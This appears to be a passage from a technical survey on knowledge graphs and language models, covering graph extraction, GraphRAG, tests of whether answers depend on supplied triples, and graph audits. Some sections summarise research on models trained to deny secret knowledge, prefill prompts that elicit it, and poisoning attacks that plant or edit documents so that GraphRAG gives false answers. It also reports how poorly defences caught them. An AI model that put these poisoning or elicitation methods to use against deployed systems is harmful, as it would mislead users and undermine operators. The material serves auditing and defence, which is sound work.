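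The models trained on conversations had seen examples of the behaviour but no description of it, so a crawl may have no statement to extract. They were also harder to audit by other means. On those given the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

### Why a missing edge does not show missing knowledge

A crawl can miss a fact the model has stored if no query covered the subject, if the model listed other facts instead, or if the model refused to answer.

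Wang and colleagues measured how much a search based only on a model's answers can miss. Their program looked for paths that support a target fact, first using only the names in the model's answers and then adding names decoded from its activations with the Jacobian lens. For each decoded name, the program asked the model whether a relation existed. The added names raised the share of targets with at least one valid path from 76% to 93% for Gemma 4 and from 91% to 96% for Qwen3.5. The models could confirm these relations when asked directly, but the program had not found them from the models' earlier answers. Even with the added names, the program found only 1,376 valid paths for Gemma 4, while a search of a reference graph found 2,794.

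A model may also recognise a fact that it cannot recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. A crawl tests recall, so a graph can lack a triple that the model would mark as true in a true-or-false question.

A model can use a fact in its answers but deny having it when asked. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a Gemma model to give advice suited to a woman but to answer, when asked, that it had no information about the user's gender. A crawl that requests facts about the user would probably get the same denial. One of the most effective ways to reveal such secrets was to write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. An auditor could try this on important gaps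 in a graph by writing the start of a sentence that would state the missing triple.

For the Harbour Clinic, an auditor might report that three of five English crawls included questions about the clinic and none of them returned a director. When asked directly in ten wordings, the model gave no name eight times and a different name each of the other two times. It also accepted an invented name as readily as "Anna Weiss". This is reasonable evidence that the model could not identify the director under those conditions. If no crawl had included a question about the clinic, the auditor should list the clinic as not covered.

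## Supplying a graph to a model and checking that its answers depend on it

Unlike an extracted graph, a supplied graph is meant to change what the model writes. But the model may still answer correctly from its weights, and that answer will not change when the developer updates the graph.

### From a document to an answer

Suppose the Harbour Clinic's newsletter contains the sentence "Anna Weiss has been acting director since March", and a user asks who ran the clinic in January. A program takes five steps to get from the newsletter to an answer, and each can lose information.

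| Step | In this example | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose or build a graph | A language model turns the sentence into (Harbour Clinic, director, Anna Weiss) | "Acting" and "since March" |
| Match the question to nodes | The clinic's name leads to the node Harbour Clinic | "In January", which matches no node |
| Retrieve part of the graph | The program fetches the ten triples that best fit the question | A triple about the previous director, if it ranks eleventh |
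| Write it into the prompt | The triple becomes a line of text | The relation's meaning, if the graph stores it as a code |
| Answer | The model names Weiss, who was not yet the director | Where the name came from |

A curated graph such as Wikidata saves the developer the work of extraction, but it contains only what its editors recorded, and a small clinic's director is probably not in it. A graph built from documents covers the developer's own subject but loses context. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) describes this loss in general terms, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, list dates, negation, conditions and uncertainty among the things a compact relation may omit. Extraction can also miss whole entities. When Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, had GPT-4o-mini build graphs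 from the texts behind two sets of questions, only about 66% of the answer entities appeared in the graphs, so a search of the triples alone could not have found the rest.

The program can retrieve single triples, paths or summaries. Answering where the clinic's director was born requires a path of two triples, both of which must be retrieved. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested the effect of missing and irrelevant triples using 125 questions about Wikidata, six models and 50 triples per prompt. Replacing about half of the triples with unrelated ones, while keeping those that lead to the answer, changed the score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the triples that lead to the answer eliminated most of the graph's benefit. A developer with a limited budget should therefore worry more about missing triples than about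 irrelevant ones. But Canedo selected the triples from the known solution to each question, so the experiment does not show how often a real search program would miss them.

How the triples were written mattered less. Their order had no measurable effect, and the choice among seven formats mattered only for questions that need a single triple, where the difference depended on whether the format gave the relation a readable name.

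In the last step, the developer has to tell the model what to do when the graph has no answer. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) shows that no fixed rule based only on the retrieved graph can reject every false statement the graph doesn't support and also keep every true statement missing from it. A developer who tells the model to use only the supplied facts will lose some true answers, while also allowing the model's own knowledge makes it harder to tell where an answer came from.

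### GraphRAG

Much of the current work builds on a system by Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*. They developed GraphRAG at Microsoft for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. Ordinary text retrieval handles these badly because it fetches only the few passages that most resemble the question. GraphRAG works in six steps:

1. Split the documents into chunks of 600 tokens.
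2. Have a language model list the entities and relationships in each chunk, with a short description of each. It can also list claims, such as dates and events.
3. Merge entities with identical names into nodes and repeated relationships into edges. The number of repetitions becomes the edge's weight.
4. Divide the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes, and divide these into smaller communities. An existing algorithm called Leiden does this.
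5. Have the model write a report on each community. If a community has too much material to fit in the prompt, the reports on its sub-communities stand in for some of the details.
6. When a question arrives, have the model write a partial answer from each batch of reports and score it from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. Drop those that score 0 and combine the best of the others into one answer.

The edges have written descriptions, so they can preserve more information than a bare triple, but they can also add details that the source does not state. In an example from Edge and colleagues, a text about the chipmaker NeoChip says that Quantum Systems acquired it in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have just begun trading. The extracted relationship has Quantum Systems owning NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded", although the text does not say when the ownership ended. Edge and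 colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may not be explicit in the source.

GraphRAG was tested on podcast transcripts and news articles, with 125 questions for each collection and a language model as judge. The tests also included a version without a graph, which summarised the original text batch by batch in the same way. Both approaches used the whole collection, and the judge rated their answers more comprehensive than those from text retrieval in 72 to 83% of comparisons. It rated the answers from text retrieval more direct.

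The graph contributed much less to this result. Compared with batch-by-batch summaries of the original text, GraphRAG's medium-level reports won 57% of the podcast comparisons on comprehensiveness, and its most detailed reports won 64% of the news comparisons. When Edge and colleagues counted the factual claims in the answers instead, they found no significant difference between the two approaches. Most of the gain over text retrieval therefore seems to come from covering the whole collection. The graph's clearer benefit is that the model can do this with much less text for each question. The top-level reports on the podcasts have about 27,000 tokens, compared with a million for the transcripts, and still beat text retrieval on comprehensiveness, although building the podcast graph first took 281 minutes.

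### When does a graph beat text retrieval?

"GraphRAG" has since become a general name for retrieval that uses a graph. Han and colleagues compared several such systems with ordinary text retrieval under the same conditions, using Llama 3.1 8B to write the answers. Most questions in Natural Questions require one fact, while those in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require several. The scores are percentages.

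| What the model receives | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| GraphRAG: entities and detailed reports | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| GraphRAG: high-level reports | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| Passages found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

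Text retrieval is best for single facts, and the better graph systems lead slightly on questions that combine facts. Bare triples score lowest in every column. HippoRAG2, which has the highest scores on both multi-fact sets, uses its graph only to find passages and then gives the model the original text. So for collections of documents, a graph looks more useful as an index than as a replacement for the text.

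The methods differ more on individual question types than on average. On MultiHop-RAG's questions about time, GraphRAG with detailed reports scored 50.6% and text retrieval 30.7%. Some questions in the set have no answer in the documents, and the model should reply that it has too little information. It did so 96.0% of the time with text passages, 80.1% with the detailed reports and 19.3% with the high-level ones. A summary on roughly the right subject seems to make the model more likely to answer anyway.

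Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, found a similar pattern with old novels and medical guidelines. On the novels, text retrieval and HippoRAG2 scored almost the same on simple facts (60.9% and 60.1%), but HippoRAG2 scored higher on questions that required connecting facts (53.4% against 42.9%). On the medical guidelines, its lead on such questions was only about three points.

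A program can make some of these connections without a graph by searching repeatedly, using what it has found to decide what to look for next. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that such multi-round search substantially improves text retrieval and narrows the gap with graph systems, which kept an advantage on complex questions with several steps.

This advantage takes much more time and many more tokens. Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare the MultiHop-RAG documents for text retrieval, 5,560 for GraphRAG and 7,702 for the graph of triples. On another benchmark, HippoRAG2 used 221 million tokens in total, compared with 33 million for text retrieval. A stronger model builds a more useful graph but costs more. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, building the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy from 71.2% to 75.1%. Prompts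 can also become very long. On the novels, Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 879 tokens for text retrieval, about 1,000 for HippoRAG2, and tens of thousands or more for GraphRAG.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the cost with EffiRAG, which reads each chunk once, writes no community reports and puts the original passages in the prompt. Answering 120 questions cost $0.41 with EffiRAG, $0.95 with the earlier graph system LightRAG and $0.15 with a good text search. A model judge preferred EffiRAG's answers on 93 questions and LightRAG's on 7. When EffiRAG was compared with the text search, the judge preferred EffiRAG's answers on 43 questions and the text search's on 21, with no consistent preference on the other 56.

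Preferences like these can depend on the length and order of the answers. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) had a model judge compare two runs of the same graph system, and one run won 90% to 10% because its answers were longer and came first. Han and colleagues found that order still affected GPT-5.4's judgements, though less than GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders.

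### Correcting the model's own triples

Wu and colleagues' system builds a small graph for each question, starting from the model's own triples instead of from documents. The graph can extend up to three steps from the entities in the question. The model then gets five chances to correct a triple or add new ones, each time with the three best paragraphs from a search. Finally, the system instructs the model to answer using only the triples in the graph.

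Accuracy with Llama-4-Scout, in percent, was as follows. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and HotpotQA need several facts per question, and SimpleQA needs one obscure fact.

| Method | CWQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no retrieval | 64.4 | 45.3 | 11.7 |
| The model's own triples | 68.1 | 48.3 | 14.1 |
| Text retrieval | 61.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 |
| The model's own triples, corrected | 68.7 | 54.8 | 37.1 |

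Writing out its own triples helped the model a little, even without new information. Correcting them helped a lot on SimpleQA but hardly at all on CWQ, where the model's own triples already covered most of what it could use. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead over text retrieval partly to more precise searches, since a doubtful triple shows exactly what to look up. But their text retrieval used only Wikipedia, while the corrections also used Google, so some of the 20-point gap on SimpleQA may come from the better source.

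Some right answers may not have come from the graph. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3 answered 64.8% of the questions correctly, although its corrected graphs contained 54.2% of the correct answers. Wu and colleagues take such a gap as a sign that the model relies on its internal knowledge. That is plausible, but a lenient judge scored the answers and may have accepted wordings that the count of answers in the graphs missed. A more direct test is to change the graph and see whether the answer changes.

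### When the graph and the model disagree

If the graph names Weiss and the model's weights favour her predecessor, the model has to give one answer or the other. Research before 2025 did not settle which source models usually follow. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) contrasts a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models relied too much on memory, with several later studies in which they followed the retrieved documents. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models accepted a coherent source contradicting their own answer when it was the only evidence in the prompt, but favoured their own answer when the prompt contained evidence for both sides. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on other work from 2024, concludes that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the prompt when their confidence is low.

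Newer results do not follow a single rule either. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave models a single source that contradicted what they had learned, without drawing attention to the conflict. Four of the five models followed the source 94 to 100% of the time, at both low and high levels of certainty. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that models almost always repeat a false statement when a coherent, persuasive paragraph supports it. A false statement may therefore influence a model more in a GraphRAG report than as a bare triple, though this would need its own experiment.

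In other settings, models often answer from memory when it conflicts with the information supplied. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), the share of answers that came from memory was 15.9%, 36.0%, 46.2% and 67.1% on four datasets of such conflicts. Intervening on the model's activations could raise or lower these baseline rates substantially.

Telling a model which source to use helps only partly. In *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse when a passage contradicted their knowledge, even when the task required them to use only the passage. When the task called for their own knowledge, contradictory passages still swayed their answers, plausible ones more than implausible ones. Because results depend so much on the data and the task, a developer cannot look up how far a model will follow a particular graph.

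### The dependence test

A developer can measure it by asking each question under four conditions. If the graph contains (Harbour Clinic, director, Anna Weiss) and the question is who directs the clinic, they are:

| Condition | The prompt contains | Answer expected if the model depends on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | no triples | not Weiss |
| Full graph | the original triple and its surroundings | Weiss |
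| Key edge removed | the surroundings only | not Weiss |
| Object changed | (Harbour Clinic, director, Paul Brandt) and the surroundings | Brandt |

The rest of the prompt, including the instruction, has to stay the same. Canedo's experiment, which comes close to the first three conditions, shows why. It used a strict instruction to answer only from the supplied facts and a permissive one that also allowed the model's own knowledge. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

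| Graph in the prompt | Strict instruction | Permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Unrelated to the question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

Under the strict instruction, the models gave almost no right answers without a graph. They could still answer many of the questions, as the 0.299 in the other column shows, but they followed the instruction. A test that used only the strict prompt would underestimate what the models can answer without a graph and so exaggerate the graph's value. Comparing strict answers with a graph to permissive answers without one causes the opposite error. Canedo at first made this comparison, which made the graph seem harmful on questions that need three or four steps, and later retracted the finding. The strict and permissive scores with a correct graph are not comparable either, because the two instructions produce answers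 in different formats and the scoring is sensitive to format.

In the permissive column, replacing the correct graph with an unrelated one lowers the score by 0.396. Most of this drop comes from losing the correct facts, not from the unrelated graph making the models ignore what they know. The score with no graph is only 0.068 higher than with the unrelated one, and two of the six models did no worse with the unrelated graph than with none.

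The fourth condition is still needed because an unrelated graph does not contain a competing answer. The new object should be of the same type as the old one and about as plausible, since *Task Matters* found that plausibility affects which source the model follows. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's written reasoning and counts a step as faithful if altering it changes the final answer. One author checked 50 of the altered steps to confirm that they were plausible and really differed from the originals.

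### Two hundred questions

In an invented example, a developer picks 200 questions that the model answers correctly with the full graph, then changes the object of the key edge for each question.

| Answer after the change | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The new object | 150 | 75% |
| The old answer | 35 | 17.5% |
| Something else | 15 | 7.5% |

In the 150 cases, the edge controlled the answer. If the developer updates such an edge, the update will usually reach the user, and so will an error or a deliberate falsehood in the graph. Suppose the model still gives the old answer in 60 of these cases when the edge is removed. It didn't need the edge for those questions, although it follows the edge when the edge contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. In the other 90, it needed the edge to answer correctly.

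The 35 old answers must have had another source. If the model also gives the old answer without a graph in, say, 25 of these cases, those answers probably came from its memory. For the other 10, the developer should check the prompt for anything else that implies the old answer, such as the triple (Anna Weiss, position, head of the Harbour Clinic). In a system that displays the retrieved path next to the answer, all 35 would have looked grounded in the graph before the change.

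The 15 remaining answers have to be read one by one. A reply that the graph conflicts with other information shows that the model processed the edge but did not follow it. An answer that gives a third name may be ordinary variation between runs. Asking the 200 questions twice with the unchanged graph measures this variation. If 10 answers differ between the two runs, most of the 15 may be noise.

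With 200 questions, the 75% is accurate to within about six percentage points. It also applies only to this model, this instruction and this mix of questions. A model may answer questions about public facts from what it learned in training instead of from the graph, but it can't do this for a company's private records, so results for the two should be reported separately.

### Mistakes that spoil the test

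The fact must change everywhere in the prompt. EffiRAG supplies source passages along with the graph, so a changed edge would contradict a passage that still names Weiss. With GraphRAG, the old fact may also remain in a community report, which the program has to regenerate after the change. If the old fact stays in the prompt, the test understates how much the answer depends on the supplied material.

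As a control, the test should also change an edge unrelated to the question. If this also changes the answer, the model may be reacting to the disturbance rather than to the fact. The removal condition has to delete the edge that matters for each question. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) deletes critical triples at random, at rates of 20% and 40%. This measures how well a system performs with an incomplete graph, but a score averaged over all questions does not show which answers depended on which edge.

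The expected answer in the fourth condition is false, so a model used as a judge may mark "Paul Brandt" wrong based on what it learned in training, even when its instructions give Brandt as the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures of this kind. Comparing answers directly with the old and new names, including their known variants, avoids the problem.

On a longer path, the developer can change one edge at a time to test whether the answer depends on it, which the retrieved path alone can't show. In Wu and colleagues' question about Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances*, the last edge leads from *West Side Story* to *Romeo and Juliet*, a connection that probably appears many times in any large model's training data. If that edge led to *Hamlet* instead and the answer were still "Romeo and Juliet", the displayed path would not be the reason for the answer.

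## Auditing a supplied graph for errors and tampering

If the dependence test shows that a model follows its graph, the next step is to audit the graph, even if people maintain it by hand. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes existing graphs as often incomplete, with some wrong or conflicting triples.

### Seven checks

An audit can go through the checks below in order. It starts with individual statements because, as *TRIAGE* (2026) argues, asking what a graph is missing makes sense only once its triples are trustworthy.

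| Check | Question for the Harbour Clinic |
|---|---|
| Source | Which sentence in which document supports (Harbour Clinic, director, Anna Weiss)? |
| Date | Since when has Weiss been director, and when did somebody last confirm it? |
| Editing rights | Who can change the triple, or the newsletter it came from? |
| Missing areas | Which clinics on the official register are not in the graph? |
| Merged entities | Does the node combine two clinics with the same name? |
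| Private content | Does the graph contain Weiss's home address or a patient's name? |
| Retrieval log | What was in the prompt when a user received the answer "Weiss"? |

A source is useful only if it leads a reader to the supporting passage. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compares three ways of retrieving information for a model. A system that queried a database directly gave 16 correct answers without a source, so users could not verify them. The graph system always supplied document IDs, because its search returned them before the model read any text, but in one case it attached 190 IDs to a wrong total.

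The graph should store the date of the newsletter, the date Weiss took over and the date of the last check separately, because they may all differ. Somebody who cannot open the graph can still change it by editing a document the program builds it from.

The auditor needs an independent list to find missing areas, because the graph alone can't show what it leaves out. For example, if the official register has 40 clinics and the graph has 31 of them, nine are missing.

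Conflicting values, such as two addresses for one clinic, can reveal a wrong merge, although some clinics do have two sites. An official registration number is safer than a name for telling clinics apart. Duplicate entries for the same entity are also common. *Less is More* (2025) notes that GraphRAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG merge entities by comparing their names as strings, which leaves many duplicates. If a clinic has two entries and an editor corrects the director's name in only one, the program can still retrieve the old name from the other.

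A search for private content has to include the source passages, entity descriptions and community reports as well as the triples. Deleting the triple with Weiss's home address does not remove the address from a report that a model has already written. The retrieval log should likewise store the whole prompt, along with the graph and model versions. It will contain users' questions, which may be private, so the operator has to limit who can read it and for how long.

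These checks can settle many disputes about a deployed system. Suppose a user complains that the system named the wrong director. The log shows whether the prompt contained Weiss's name, the source shows where the name came from, and the date shows whether the information was outdated. The dependence test is still needed to show whether the model used the triple.

The checks also reveal little about the model's weights. If the developer replaced the model, the first six checks would give the same results. The log would contain new answers, but an answer that matches the prompt may still have come from the weights. Similarly, deleting a home address from the graph and its derived data stops the program from retrieving the address, but a model that learned it in training may still produce it.

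### Errors in building a graph from documents

When a language model builds the graph, it can extract a false triple from a reliable document. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", from which an extractor may produce (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). In an example from *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026), a company's report gives its net cash as 27.1 billion Swedish kronor, but the extracted figure is 27.2 billion.

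Such errors can be fairly rare. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined all 6,014 triples that a model had extracted in the first round of 100 research tasks and found problems with about 144 of them (2.4%). In most of these (1.48% of all triples), the evidence was relevant to the relation but did not directly state it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the meaning or direction of a relation. One triple reversed the causation given in the evidence by stating that media misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people worsens legal barriers for transgender people.

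A program can look for unsupported triples if the model quotes its evidence for each one. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), the extractor returns a quotation with each triple, and a program compares the quotation with the original document. The program flags the triple if the similarity is below a threshold of 70, 75 or 80 out of 100. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely invented its evidence.

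This test can miss small changes that reverse the meaning. One common similarity score is

100 × 2m / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two texts in characters and m is the number of characters they share in the same order. The sentence about Einstein has 65 characters. Without "not" and one space it has 61, all of which match, so the score is 100 × 122 / 126, or about 97. The false quotation passes easily. A quotation can also be exact and still fail to support the triple, so somebody has to read the two together, at least for a sample.

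### How well do extraction tools agree?

In *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts* (CEUR workshop proceedings, volume 4085), Yamamoto, Kabal and colleagues (2025) compared three extraction tools on three computer science abstracts. They matched each tool's triples by hand against a human-prepared reference set, accepting differences in wording. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's triples that matched the reference, and recall is the share of reference triples that the tool found. Each cell gives the scores for the three abstracts in the same order.

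| Tool and model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLMGraphTransformer, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.53, 0.43 |
| KGGen, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15, 0.40, 0.37 | 0.18, 0.40, 0.48 |
| KGGen, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30, 0.54, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.74 |
| GT2KG, GPT-4 | 0.14, 0.57, 0.82 | 0.09, 0.27, 0.39 |

Yamamoto and colleagues tested the tools on three abstracts, which is too few to rank them. They credit GT2KG with the highest precision overall, and it did score highest on two abstracts, but its average of 0.51 is about the same as LLMGraphTransformer's 0.52. The low agreement between the tools is more informative. Only one of the 15 reference triples for one abstract appeared in every tool's output. No tool found the three triples about the causes of a critical issue in power networks.

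This comparison counts a triple as wrong if the reference set omits it, even when the text supports it, so a precision of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the triples are false. A developer also needs the kind of figure given in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, where 2.4% is the share of extracted triples that the evidence does not properly support. That share does not count facts that the extractor missed.

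*KGCQual* (2026) is a broader evaluation, covering eight extractors and three datasets. It scores errors in a triple's nouns and verbs, so lower scores are better. On one dataset, ClausIE, an older tool that uses grammatical rules, scored 0.223 and the best language model scored 0.277. On another, ClausIE scored 0.254 and the same model scored 0.237. The language models tested include Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so newer ones may do better. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) built graphs from the same medical texts with GT2KG and KGGen and found noise in both. A developer should therefore test a tool on the documents it will process.

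### Tampering with the source texts

An attacker can also cause errors on purpose. In the following studies, the attacker can add or edit documents used to build the graph but cannot change the model. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried an older attack, designed for ordinary text retrieval, on questions that require several facts, and then a new attack designed for graphs. The table gives the percentage of targeted questions that received a wrong answer.

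| Questions | Older attack on text retrieval | Older attack on GraphRAG | New attack on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4 | 57.6 | 91.1 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 81.1 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 83.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4 | 68.4 | 98.2 |

GraphRAG was harder to mislead with the older attack partly because a model that reads true and false statements about an entity together while building the graph tends to describe the entity correctly. But many questions can depend on the same relation in a graph, so a single false relation can make all their answers wrong. The figures above count any wrong answer as a success. When Liang and colleagues counted only a particular wrong answer, the new attack succeeded 74 to 95% of the time.

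Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, studied an attacker who can only make small edits to existing texts. In one experiment, they tried to damage the graph as a whole by changing 60 of the 134,072 words (less than 0.05%) in a text about the Russo-Ukrainian War. GraphRAG's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, and LightRAG's fell from 90% to 45%. The test sets had only 20 to 30 questions per document, so the drop for GraphRAG represents roughly 9 to 14 answers.

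Counting nodes and edges would not have revealed this damage. The GraphRAG graph had 379 edges before the edits and 390 afterwards, but only 28% of the original edges remained. Some of the change may be ordinary variation between builds, which an auditor can measure by building the graph twice from the unedited text.

Wen and colleagues also tried to produce particular wrong answers and succeeded for 93.1% of the targeted questions about *The Little Prince*. Their edits changed an average of 155 of 94,496 words, or about 0.16%. The figure they report, less than 0.06% of the text, is for the smallest edit.

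In *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds documents to produce a chosen false answer. The strongest version succeeded 73.1% of the time on average when GraphRAG searched for entities and relations close to the question, but only 33.1% when it answered from community reports. The averages were 67.0% and 52.1% for LightRAG's two corresponding search modes, and 62.8% for HippoRAG2. With ordinary text retrieval, all the attacks tested succeeded about 80% of the time. This supports the finding that a graph offers some protection, but far from enough.

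An attack on the graph was less effective than an attack on the text in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026). The thesis tested a LightRAG system on UK building regulations with 150 questions. Each attack was meant to replace a correct value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, with a wrong one. The text attack succeeded for 33 questions and the graph attack for 22, the opposite of the thesis's prediction.

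The scoring was much stricter than in the earlier studies. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. Under the text attack, the success rate was only 22%, although about 60% of answers omitted the correct value. This scoring also excluded some harmful answers. In three further cases, the attacker added a fabricated amendment to the rules. All 18 answers repeated it as current, but many counted as correct because they still mentioned the original value.

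### Which defences work?

Defences that look for suspicious text performed badly. Liang and colleagues tested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It hardly beat guessing at detecting attack texts written by GPT-4o. When a weaker model wrote the attack texts, catching 80% of them meant also flagging 60% of the genuine texts. The detectors Wen and colleagues tested also missed nearly all the edits. Three standard defences tested in *KEPo*, including rewording the user's question, lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

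These checks can also miss tampering in the parts of the graph that the system generates itself. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) studied tampering with graph structure, summaries and numerical scores, and the two defences it tested missed more than 99% of the changes. A tampered summary still reads like normal text, and a numerical score contains no text for a text detector to examine.

Information about sources helped more. When Liang and colleagues labelled genuine passages as more trustworthy than the attacker's, the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. But they knew which passages were the attacker's, whereas a developer would have to decide which sources deserve less trust.

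Yingyan He compared three defences against the graph attack. The first used a list of approved documents and kept text from any other document out of the model's prompt. The second checked the graph's values against a table taken from the official rules. The third withheld the answer unless a second model could confirm it from the cited evidence.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Refused answers | Correct on attacked questions | Correct on other questions |
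|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| List of approved documents | 2.3 | 0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| Check of the graph | 16.7 | 0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Check of the answer | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |

The answer check mostly refused to answer, even when nobody had attacked the question, so the low rate of successful attacks doesn't show that it works. An evaluation of a defence must therefore also report refusals and accuracy on ordinary questions.

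The list worked much better, and one variant of the filter also reduced accuracy on unattacked questions by 32 percentage points. But the list does not check whether a document is true. It stores a hash of each approved file, a short code calculated from the contents, which reveals any later change. If somebody edited the document before the developer approved it, the list will accept the edited version.

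In a separate test, Yingyan He added a genuine amendment to the system but left it off the list of approved documents. The filter blocked the amendment's passages, but its wording still reached the prompt for 14 of 16 questions through entity and relation descriptions that had no record of their source. False text can reach the prompt the same way. Applying the list before building the graph is safer because it keeps unapproved documents from contributing to the descriptions.

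### When an extracted graph becomes a reference

A developer may also supply a general-purpose knowledge graph extracted from a model, such as GPTKB 2.0. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 of its entities and found that 36.8% were not in Wikidata. At that rate, the whole graph has nearly 590,000 such entities, which would appeal to a developer who needs wide coverage. Most of them probably exist, since people could verify 96% of a separate sample of 200. But a false statement about one of them is harder to catch, because there is no Wikidata entry to compare it with.

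Suppose GPT-5.1 has nothing stored about the director of the Harbour Clinic. The following invented case shows how a guess could come to look like an established fact:

1. During a crawl, GPT-5.1 guesses that the director is Anna Weiss, and the program records (Harbour Clinic, director, Anna Weiss).
2. A developer copies the triple into a supplied graph without noting that it came from a model.
3. A chatbot retrieves the triple, answers "Anna Weiss" and cites the graph.
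4. Somebody puts the answer on a web page about local clinics.
5. An automated judge finds the page while checking the original triple and marks the triple as true. A later model trains on the page and also names Weiss.

The name now appears in a graph, on a web page and in the answers of two models, but all of these appearances come from one guess. The dependence test would not expose the problem, because the chatbot does follow the false triple and so could pass. Asking GPT-5.1 to check the graph would not help much, since it may guess the same name again.

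Some graphs also contain deliberate falsehoods. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes that owners add false statements to their own graphs so that stolen copies become unreliable. A developer who reuses a copy of unknown origin could pass these statements on to users.

### A record of origin

GPTKB 2.0 records its crawl and its merges, but these records trace a statement back only as far as an answer from GPT-5.1, which has no source document. They help researchers studying the model but give no independent reason to believe the statement.

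To prevent the loop, each triple in a supplied graph needs a record of:

- the model, prompt and date, if it came from a model, or the document, version and passage, if it came from a text;
- any outside evidence for it, and where that evidence came from;
- who checked it, when, and what has changed since.

Programs have to copy this record wherever they copy the triple, including into descriptions and answers. Anyone checking the triple should count evidence with the same origin only once. In the invented case, the judge could trace the web page back through the chatbot and the supplied graph to GPT-5.1's guess, and so would have no independent evidence that Weiss runs the clinic. Most web pages have no such record, so the judge should prefer a source whose writer could know the answer independently, such as the clinic's own announcement or an official register.

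With this precaution, reusing an extracted graph can be sensible. A developer who needs the directors of 500 clinics could take candidate names from the graph, check each against the register, and record the register as the source. The model's output saves some searching, but the supplied triples no longer depend on it.

Checking every triple is impractical for a very large graph, but a random sample can show whether one part of it is good enough. If 300 randomly chosen triples all prove correct, an auditor can be about 95% confident that the error rate in that part is below 1%. In a part with a million triples, up to 10,000 could still be false. The result doesn't apply to other parts of the graph, so obscure entities and sensitive relations need their own samples.

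The acceptable error rate depends on how the graph is used. The GPTKB website has a tool that uses the graph to decide whether "Mercury" in a text means the planet or the Roman god, and a reader can often spot a mistake from the surrounding sentence. A patient who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine usually cannot tell that the answer is wrong, so each triple about doses must be checked against a medical source.
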